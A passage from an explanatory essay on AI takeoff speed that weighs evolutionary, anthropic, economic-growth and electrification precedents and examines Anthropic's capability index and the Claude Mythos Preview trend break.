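All of these starting points are defensible. Primates already had fairly large brains, animals were the first to have brains at all, and natural selection has operated since life began. Changing only the start of evolution moves the answer from six weeks to nearly eight years, and changing the start of the leap as well brings it down to two hours.

Calendar years are also a poor measure of AI research, because far more people and computers work on it now than in 1955. Suppose the total effort doubles every two years. The most recent 1.4% of all the effort ever spent on AI would then have taken about two weeks, rather than the one year we get by counting time. Nothing in the method justifies assuming that the leap takes up the same share of both histories, either. Yudkowsky's remark that 10,000 years is an eyeblink in evolutionary time is true, but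 it doesn't tell us how long a similar leap would take in AI research.

### Whether developers would meet the leap suddenly

The ape case is still good evidence that small changes to a mind can bring very large gains, although people could only have found themselves on a planet where this had happened. But Christiano claims that people who look for these gains will achieve them gradually, and the ape case can't be used to test that claim because evolution was not directed at those gains.

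AI does have one shortcoming that resembles the waste Pope described in animals. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then checking whether it remembered in a new conversation. It would not, though a person would. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that weak long-term memory may be holding AI back, and that something might "click" once developers fix it. An AI that learned permanently from its work and shared the lessons with all its copies would have something like human culture, but much faster.

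Developers know about this problem and have already given chatbots notes that carry over between conversations. If each partial solution makes AI somewhat more useful, the benefits will come in stages, as Christiano expects. If partial solutions do little until one works well enough for knowledge to accumulate, the gain could come suddenly even though developers were looking for it. Unlike fossils, experiments on AI memory can help distinguish these possibilities.

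## Evidence from an event that observers depend on

Human evolution differs from the other precedents because observers depend on it. People would still have been around to notice if the atomic bomb had failed or DeepMind had never built AlphaGo, but nobody would be here if intelligence had never evolved on Earth. This is an *observation selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only outcomes that produce observers can be observed. It limits what we can infer from the human case about how hard intelligence is to produce, and so about how easily AI developers might find whatever separated humans from other apes.

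### A likelihood ratio of one

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two hypotheses. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. Under *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence.

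If someone had picked Earth at random from all the planets with life, finding intelligence here would be overwhelming evidence that it evolves easily. But every civilisation that asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. On the simplest treatment, which takes the existence of observers as given, the likelihood ratio is therefore

P(intelligence evolved here | easy) ÷ P(intelligence evolved here | hard) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

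and nobody's odds should change. A poll of lottery winners has the same problem. All of them hold a winning ticket, whether the chance of winning was one in ten or one in ten million.

This matters for AI because the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too, and before long. Their argument assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

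In one version of the argument, engineers would run evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all living animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. At 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take about 10³⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, though nobody knows how much. But if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, they should expect to need a million such replays.

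### The hard-steps model

The date when intelligence appeared may be more informative than the fact that it appeared. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans had taken about 5 billion years to appear, roughly half the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime. He saw no reason why evolution and the burning of a star should take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took far longer, most planets would run out of time, and on the few where intelligence did evolve, it would often appear late. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably very rare.

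He attributed the rarity to *hard steps*, necessary events that each take much longer on average than the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years and needs one step that takes a trillion years on average. On the rare planets where the step happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the 5 billion years, so the average date is halfway through. If the step took a quadrillion years on average, it would happen in time on far fewer planets, but the average date would still be halfway through.

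The same thing happens with *n* hard steps that must occur in order within a window *T*:

1. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the chance per year of each step once the previous one has happened. Because these chances are tiny, the probability of completing all the steps by time *t* is approximately λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ ÷ n!.
2. To look only at the planets that succeed, divide this by the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. The λs cancel, which leaves (t ÷ T)ⁿ as the share of successful planets that have finished by time *t*.
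3. The average finishing time is then nT ÷ (n + 1). The steps divide the window into *n* + 1 gaps, counting the time left over at the end, and all the gaps have the same average length:

average gap = T ÷ (n + 1)

With four hard steps in 5 billion years, the average gap is therefore a billion years, however hard the steps are:

| Average wait for each of four steps | Planets that finish in 5 billion years | Average gap on those planets |
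|---|---|---|
| 50 billion years | 1 in 260,000 | About 1 billion years |
| 5 trillion years | 1 in 24 trillion | About 1 billion years |

Steps of unequal difficulty can also appear to take similar amounts of time. Hanson imagined someone with an hour to pick five locks, whose average picking times range from 36 seconds to 100 hours. If we only hear about successes, we might learn that the three hardest locks took 15, 17 and 19 minutes. We could not tell from those times which lock takes one hour on average and which takes a hundred.

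The dates are evidence about the *number* of hard steps, because a long series of them would usually finish close to the deadline. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by Hanson for an Earth with 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as ours, which is (4.4 ÷ 5.5)⁷ assuming a window of 5.5 billion years. With 50 hard steps, it would be about one in 70,000. Carter at first proposed one or two, but raised his estimate to between four and eight when climate research suggested that Earth had about 1 billion habitable years left instead of 5 billion.

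The mathematics also applies to cancer, which according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) typically requires six or seven hard mutations. Doctors can measure how improbable cancer is by counting the people who never get it, but nobody can yet count the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

Hard steps are also unlikely to fall very close together. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Suppose there were six hard steps, and the last was the appearance of humans. The other five could have fallen anywhere in the preceding 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million is only about 0.7%. The change from apes to humans may still have been a hard step.

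### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

The likelihood ratio of 1 depends on a disputed rule about what people should infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

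Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some set of observers, such as all the people God created. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, while after tails only 1% are. If you find yourself in one of those rooms, you should therefore be 99% confident of heads.

The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, which brings you back to even odds.

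If the set of observers is all evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption gives the ratio of 1. The self-indication assumption favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because there would be that many times more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily. Even biological evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would barely offset this.

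Few scientists would want to settle a question about biology this firmly with so little biological evidence. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of it. Its defenders accept this consequence. Anyone who argues from human existence alone that intelligence evolves easily has to defend the assumption or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

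### Traits that evolved more than once

Some facts about evolution avoid this problem because observers could have existed without them. Suppose echolocation, the use of echoes to find prey or obstacles, is found on 1% of planets with observers like us under one hypothesis and on 100% under another. People could exist without echolocating bats, so finding echolocation on Earth favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 100.

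The independent evolution of clever animals provides similar evidence, because human existence required only one line of animals to become clever. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food.

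Shulman and Bostrom infer that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's or an elephant's abilities was probably not extremely hard. This could be misleading because nervous systems may have evolved only once, and the shared ancestor could have had a very lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. Eyes, for instance, evolved separately in many animals, but all rely on proteins already present in a common ancestor. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could never extend to human level, much as a chess program can't easily be extended to other tasks.

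Shulman lists three remaining explanations in slides on the website of MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, reaching it from the level of chimpanzees and crows may be a hard step, or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend. The fact that only humans reached this level doesn't decide between them, because the first species to get there may have stopped others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, perhaps including the Neanderthals.

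Repeated evolution therefore provides evidence mainly about how animals became clever, the stage that matters least to the ape argument. No other surviving lineage has gone from clever animal to human, so that step still has only one case.

### Life's early start

Scientists studying the origin of life have done the most to develop statistics for reasoning from a single case. Observers can't exist unless life begins, but it didn't have to begin as early as it did, so its early start could in principle be evidence that life starts easily.

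Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, assumed that life has a constant chance λ of starting in any given period while conditions allow. Let *a* be the time life took to appear, and *b* the longest it could have taken while still leaving time for observers to evolve. The probability of so early a start, given that observers exist, is

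(1 − e^(−λa)) ÷ (1 − e^(−λb))

When λ is very large, this is close to 1, and when λ is very small, it is close to *a* ÷ *b*. The likelihood ratio in favour of an easy start is therefore at most about *b* ÷ *a*. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life had 3 billion years to start and took 0.2 billion, which gives a ratio of 15. In their conservative cases, it had 0.9 billion and took 0.8 billion, which gives 1.1. Both the early date and the long time available are too uncertain to rule out the low figure.

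They also tried three ways of spreading their initial belief over possible values of λ. Treating all rates as equally likely led them to conclude that life starts easily, and treating all average waiting times as equally likely led them to conclude that it does not. The evidence made almost no difference to either conclusion. They preferred to treat each tenfold range of λ as equally likely, from once per trillion years to once per million years. The evidence then lowers the probability that life starts less than once per billion years from 50% to about 12% by their figure, though their formula and inputs give closer to 9%. If the range extends down to a rate at which life would start about once in the observable universe, the same evidence and calculation give about 38%.

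The astronomer David Kipping tried to reduce this dependence. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats the speed at which intelligence evolves as unknown too, and compares only the extremes in which life starts very quickly or very slowly. Let *t* be the time before the first sign of life, and *T* the whole habitable period:

- If life starts quickly and intelligence evolves slowly, intelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in *T*. We can date its arrival relative to the origin of life only to within *t*, so the probability of what we observe is t ÷ T.
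- If both are slow, the probability is 2t² ÷ T². The factor of 2 arises because both waits have to fit into *T* together, which rules out half of the possible combinations.

Dividing one by the other gives odds of T ÷ 2t in favour of a quick start. If intelligence evolves faster than this assumes, the odds are higher, so this is a minimum. With *T* at 5.3 billion years, the results are:

| Evidence of early life | Age, billion years | Minimum odds for a quick start |
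|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil microbial mats in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in ancient crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last common ancestor of all life, dated from genes | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) gives the highest figure, which passes the 10 to 1 threshold that statisticians conventionally call strong evidence. However, the stated uncertainty runs from 9.9 to 18.4, and Kipping warns that the new date for the common ancestor may not survive scrutiny. Even if life starts quickly under conditions like the early Earth's, it could still be rare, because those conditions may be rare.

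Even if the evidence favours a quick start by 13 to 1, someone who began at 100 to 1 against it should still be at nearly 8 to 1 against. Spiegel and Turner pointed out that a second, independent origin of life, perhaps on Mars, would be much stronger evidence. Our existence guarantees that we find life on our own planet, but not on a neighbouring one.

The 2020 analysis found much weaker evidence about intelligence. Intelligence took billions of years to evolve on Earth, so Kipping could rule out that it usually evolves very quickly. But he found odds of only about 3 to 2 that it would rarely evolve again if Earth's history restarted.

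### Oxygen and the late arrival of humans

Carter's and Kipping's calculations both treat the chance of each step as roughly constant while a planet is habitable. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the chance of humans was zero for most of Earth's history. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived only during about the last 9% of Earth's history. If Earth stays suitable for another billion years, humans arrived less than a third of the way through the period in which they could live here. Their arrival would then not be suspiciously late, which removes Carter's reason for expecting hard steps.

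Carter had argued in 2007 that because living things produced oxygen, its rise may itself have been a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues accept that their alternative fails if the rise of oxygen was improbable, but they argue that the rise was only a matter of time once microbes had evolved photosynthesis that releases oxygen.

They also doubt that a step must have been improbable because it happened only once. A successful species can occupy the available habitat and keep out later rivals, and evidence of other occurrences can disappear. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. They then found an amoeba whose ancestors had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of its kind are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years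 ago, nobody would have recognised them as a separate case.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They concede that five popular candidates for hard steps (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and that the model predicts such even spacing. Astronomers may be able to test the alternatives by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If oxygen is common on the older ones, the early steps were probably not hard.

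Humans' late arrival has other possible explanations. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend Carter's model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. Because several explanations could account for the same date, humans' lateness is weak evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, and it isn't evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

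### The bearing on takeoff speed

All this evidence is about how hard it was to reach human-level intelligence, while takeoff is about what happens afterwards. People would exist no matter whether going far beyond human level is quick, slow or impossible. The observation selection effect therefore doesn't favour either a fast or a slow takeoff.

Observer selection weakens the ape argument's inference from evolution's success to AI developers' success. If the change from apes to humans was a hard step, most planets with chimpanzee-like animals never produce anything like humans. The 7 million years it took on Earth would then reflect luck rather than the typical time needed, which is another reason not to convert that figure into years of AI research.

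The size of the effect is separate from its probability, since humans ended up far more powerful than chimpanzees whether the change was likely or extremely unlikely. Observers could also have evolved through a long series of gradual improvements, so their existence did not guarantee an abrupt leap. Any abruptness in the record is therefore still evidence, though with the usual weaknesses of a single case.

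Shulman and Bostrom's two hypotheses also make it harder to argue from human evolution that human-level AI is both easy to reach and likely to arrive suddenly. Non-hard Intelligence, as they define it, includes a smooth path of improvement, which suggests that AI will be relatively easy to build and will improve gradually. Under Hard Intelligence there is no smooth path, so a breakthrough could be abrupt, but developers might search for a very long time before making one. Someone who argues for both ease and suddenness needs a further reason, such as a threshold somewhere along an easy path.

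AI research can supply better evidence on these questions because observers exist even when it fails. When a training run produces nothing useful, developers can still record it. They can also count how many changes they tried, how many helped and by how much, which nobody can do for the planets where intelligence never evolved.

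## The Industrial Revolution and electrification

People who expect a slow takeoff have favourite precedents too. The Industrial Revolution transformed the economy, but too gradually to be dated to a particular day, and factories took decades to make good use of electricity. Unlike examples from Go programs or fossils, these cases show how a whole economy changes. But there have been only two or three changes in economic growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so gradualists are also reasoning from very little evidence.

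### A smooth curve and a change of speed

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Christiano's view with a long chart of British output, on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to find because the curve is so smooth. But a curve can look smooth even when the growth rate changes enormously. By one of Hanson's estimates, world output doubled every 860 years under farming and every 58 years from about 1730. The later rate is only 1.2% a year, which people would barely notice from one year to the next, but each of those years brought as much growth as about 15 years under farming. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks gradual on a chart of output, which never jumped, even though the growth rate broke with everything that came before.

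Even a close copy of the Industrial Revolution could feel very fast today. In the same estimate, the economy's doubling time fell from 58 years to 15 around 1903. Suppose AI takes the economy through the same stages 43 times faster, starting from a doubling time of 20 years instead of 860. The 173 years from 1730 to 1903 would shrink to four, and the economy would end up doubling every four months. This would still be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output would double over four years before it first doubled in one.

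### Hanson's growth modes

These estimates come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He divided two million years of world output into *growth modes*, long periods in which output doubles at a steady pace. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually outgrows the rest.

Hanson fitted two models to the data. One is a sum of four exponential curves. The other, which he preferred, has three curves and lets each transition be sharp or gradual.

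| Mode | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, four-curve model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed intermediate mode | None | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

In the preferred model, the change from hunting to farming was sharp, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. The change from farming to industry was so gradual that industry's contribution would not overtake farming's until 2020.

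Hanson then asked how fast a further mode might be:

1. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming.
2. Assume that the next mode will speed up growth by a similar factor.
3. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 gives a doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks.

He got 2.1 weeks from a third comparison, between hunting and the much slower growth of animal brains before it. He called the result "remarkably precise", but two or three similar numbers do not justify that description. If the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the first two, each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one, so the next has only a one in three chance of falling between the earlier two. Counting the growth of animal brains as well raises the chance of falling within the observed range to one in two.

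We can also calculate a 95% interval. Measured in doublings, the two speed-ups are 7.95 and 7.17, with an average of 7.56 and a standard deviation of 0.546. If such speed-ups follow a bell curve, the interval for the next one is

7.56 ± 12.7 × 0.546 × √1.5

or about −0.9 to 16.1 doublings. The multiplier of 12.7 is so large because two observations say very little about how much such values vary. With hundreds of observations it would be about 2. Converted back into time, the interval for the next doubling time runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years. At the upper end, the economy would grow more slowly than in Hanson's industrial mode.

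Even this interval depends on the preferred model. The four-curve model fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and its speed-ups imply a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson called the changes in growth rate remarkably consistent, with each mode 150 to 300 times faster than the one before. That is true only if the Industrial Revolution was one transition. The four-curve model splits it into two, with speed-ups of about 15 and 4.

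The date of the next transition is just as uncertain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it would end in 1996 or 1976 under the preferred model, and both dates had already passed. A different way of counting the doublings gave 2067 or 2075.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted only 22-fold. His preferred model has since overestimated growth. Its figures imply that output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

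The transition could be very fast. In one of Hanson's illustrations, a new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### Roodman's accelerating curve

Perhaps there were no separate modes, and growth has simply been speeding up all along. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, developed this idea, building on a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. The central equation is

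growth rate = s × yᴮ

where *y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If it is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. A plausible reason is that more people have more ideas, and better technology then supports more people.

Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each time output doubles, its growth rate therefore rises by 46%, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Doubling times that shrink like this add up to a finite total, even if there are infinitely many of them:

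1 + 0.68 + 0.68² + … ≈ 3.2

The curve therefore reaches infinity about 3.2 doubling times after the start of any doubling. Roodman's full model also allows for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. Its median date for the explosion is 2047, and it gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that no explosion ever happens.

Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He didn't believe that output could become infinite, since physics forbids it. An older forecast of this kind shows why the date deserves little trust. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. By 2020, population was growing by only about 1%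 a year.

Economic growth has also fallen below the curve. Without the shocks and other refinements, the growth rate at any moment is 1 ÷ (B × years left until the explosion), so an explosion in 2047 would imply growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. One reason may be that richer people now have fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more people and more ideas. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that machines able to replace human labour could change this, but finds it unclear whether to rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

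On Roodman's chart, with both axes on logarithmic scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations" around a straight line. They may still have been more than random variation. Fitted to data ending in 1700, his model gave only about a 10% chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. One result with a 10% chance is weak evidence against a smooth curve, but Roodman accepted that growth may well speed up in separate episodes.

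### Garfinkel's criticism of the data

Both models depend on estimates of how much people produced thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced some of these estimates to their sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson himself calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

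Garfinkel agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older acceleration, and thought a one-off change fitted the evidence at least as well.

Christiano defended the smooth curve in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, but one of his own calculations shows that the case for acceleration before the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the population in the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase. That is far too much, so growth must have been slower before. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much more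 believable and requires no acceleration.

With so little data, much of the argument was about which explanation was more plausible before looking at the data. Christiano preferred a single curve with random variation because it has fewer parameters to adjust. Garfinkel thought that farming and industrial societies were too different for one simple equation to describe both. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy, had little education or organised research, and lacked many modern laws and financial institutions.

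Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, because separate causes would normally change at different times, so their combined effect would be gradual. Garfinkel answered that the causes could have triggered one another. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that a trade boom raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, while cheap coal made them affordable to run. The new methods then spread to other countries. If Allen is right, the Industrial Revolution was less evenly spread than Hanson's world figures suggest, because England industrialised long before other countries.

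By the end, Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed more about the past than about the future. Christiano said that long-run history left him at "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth would accelerate again soon, and he didn't think Garfinkel's objections should change that. That history does count against assuming that growth will always stay near its present rate. But the data can't show whether the next acceleration, if there is one, will be a smooth rise or a sudden break.

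### How factories adopted electricity

Electrification is better documented. The economist Paul David made it famous as a precedent in 1990, when he was trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Inventors had developed the dynamo, which generates electricity, by the 1870s, but as DeLong recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, factories needed nearly half a century to reorganise around it.

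The History News Network explains why electric power barely improved factory productivity at first. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and managers placed machines where the belts could reach them, even if this made the work flow badly. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but when factory owners first switched to electric power, they replaced only the steam engine.

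The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let factories arrange machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places the change from belts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930, and finds that it let factories produce more from the same labour and equipment.

The productivity gains from electrification came quickly once they began. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War and call it a "discontinuity". Electrification is therefore a precedent for a long delay followed by a surge, but people who cite it as evidence of gradual change usually mention only the delay.

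Electricity also had more than one kind of effect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity growth only until everyone has it, after which output stays higher but grows at the old rate. The paper contrasts it with the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects on growth lasted longer. The microscope is the most relevant to takeoff because it helped people make further discoveries. If AI mainly resembles the light bulb, we should expect a level shift in output, but if it speeds up research, it could change the growth rate.

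### AI as a normal technology

The best-known use of this history in the AI debate is by two computer scientists. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, and they reject fast takeoff. "Normal" technologies, as they use the word, include electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that AI will be unimportant. They separate three processes:

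- *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* turns those methods into products.
- *Adoption* happens when people and organisations decide to use the products.

Technologies can be improved and adopted at different speeds. Factories changed long after the dynamo was invented. That delay is evidence about adoption, but we can infer little from it about how fast inventors could have improved the dynamo.

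Early figures on AI use fit the analogy in one respect, because many people had the technology before they had reorganised their work around it, as with electric power in the early factories. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5%. These figures date from 2024, however, and the models have since improved a great deal and gained many more users.

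The same figures show where the analogy fails. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI popular, had been available for less than two years at the time. Nearly two decades after the first power stations, there was still little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient. AI spreads faster because it reaches people through computers and phones they already own, while a factory owner had to buy motors and often needed a new building. Unlike a dynamo, AI can also help people reorganise their work, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records.

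The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies. She is right, because we would expect a slow start whether AI is like electricity or is about to transform the economy much faster, so observing one does little to distinguish the two possibilities.

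By November 2026, the two men were taking faster progress more seriously. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years. They don't regard such delays as fixed, and want researchers to look for ways to speed up trials.

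This position is compatible with a very fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, which depends on what AI can do and not on how widely people use it. Recursive self-improvement requires AI companies to use AI in their own research, but hospitals and factories don't have to adopt it first. AI companies are unusually well placed to adopt AI because they build the models and work mostly in software. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that some of this adoption has happened.

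Kapoor and colleagues also make an argument about the research loop that doesn't rely on electrification. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers, though it can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions and judge the results. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which will give more direct evidence about the loop than the history of factories can.

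## Claude Mythos Preview, a model above the trend

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Some people took its scores as a sign that AI progress was speeding up. Anthropic released three more Mythos models by November, and their scores can be used to test that idea, whereas nobody can rerun the Industrial Revolution to test a theory about it.

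### How the index works

Anthropic tracks progress by combining each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one score. Any single benchmark eventually stops being useful because models solve nearly all of it. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's published index and added its own private tests, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

The index uses *item response theory*, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different exams. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, the usual formula is

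expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test, which helps when the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should score 73%, one 20 points above should score 98.2%, and one 25 points above should score 99.3%. The last two models are 5 points apart, which is more than four months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, but their scores differ by only about one percentage point. Easy benchmarks therefore barely distinguish between strong models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, most available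 benchmarks were too easy for it, which made its score unusually uncertain.

### The slope ratio

To look for acceleration, Anthropic considers only models that set a new record on the index. It picks a date as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides one slope by the other:

slope ratio = recent slope ÷ earlier slope

A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of the jump, gives the slopes behind these two ratios. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

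The steeper slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only model to set a record after Opus 4.6. It also depends on the release date. The two announcements were 61 days apart, which at 67.4 points a year is a gain of about 11 points. If Anthropic had announced the model two months later, the same gain would have taken twice as long and the ratio would have been just over 2. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, so the date was partly the company's choice.

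Anthropic checked whether the bend was real by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release, in case every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Anthropic's biggest worry was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Anthropic said it did not know whether later models would continue the new slope.

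### Who or what caused the gain

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI research progress into one. If earlier AI models had caused the bend, it could have been the start of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic concluded that they had not, though with less confidence than for any previous model.

The most direct evidence came from the people who made the advances behind the gain. They told Anthropic that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them. Their account would be nearly decisive if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic keeps the advances secret and gave further details only to external reviewers.

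Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from weaker models, so its score doesn't measure how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but the next models may still depart from the trend.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at large scale, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates a larger effect, with a fourfold gain making progress about 1.75 times as fast.

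These estimates are further apart than they look. Suppose progress rises with a fixed power of productivity:

speed of progress = productivityᵉ

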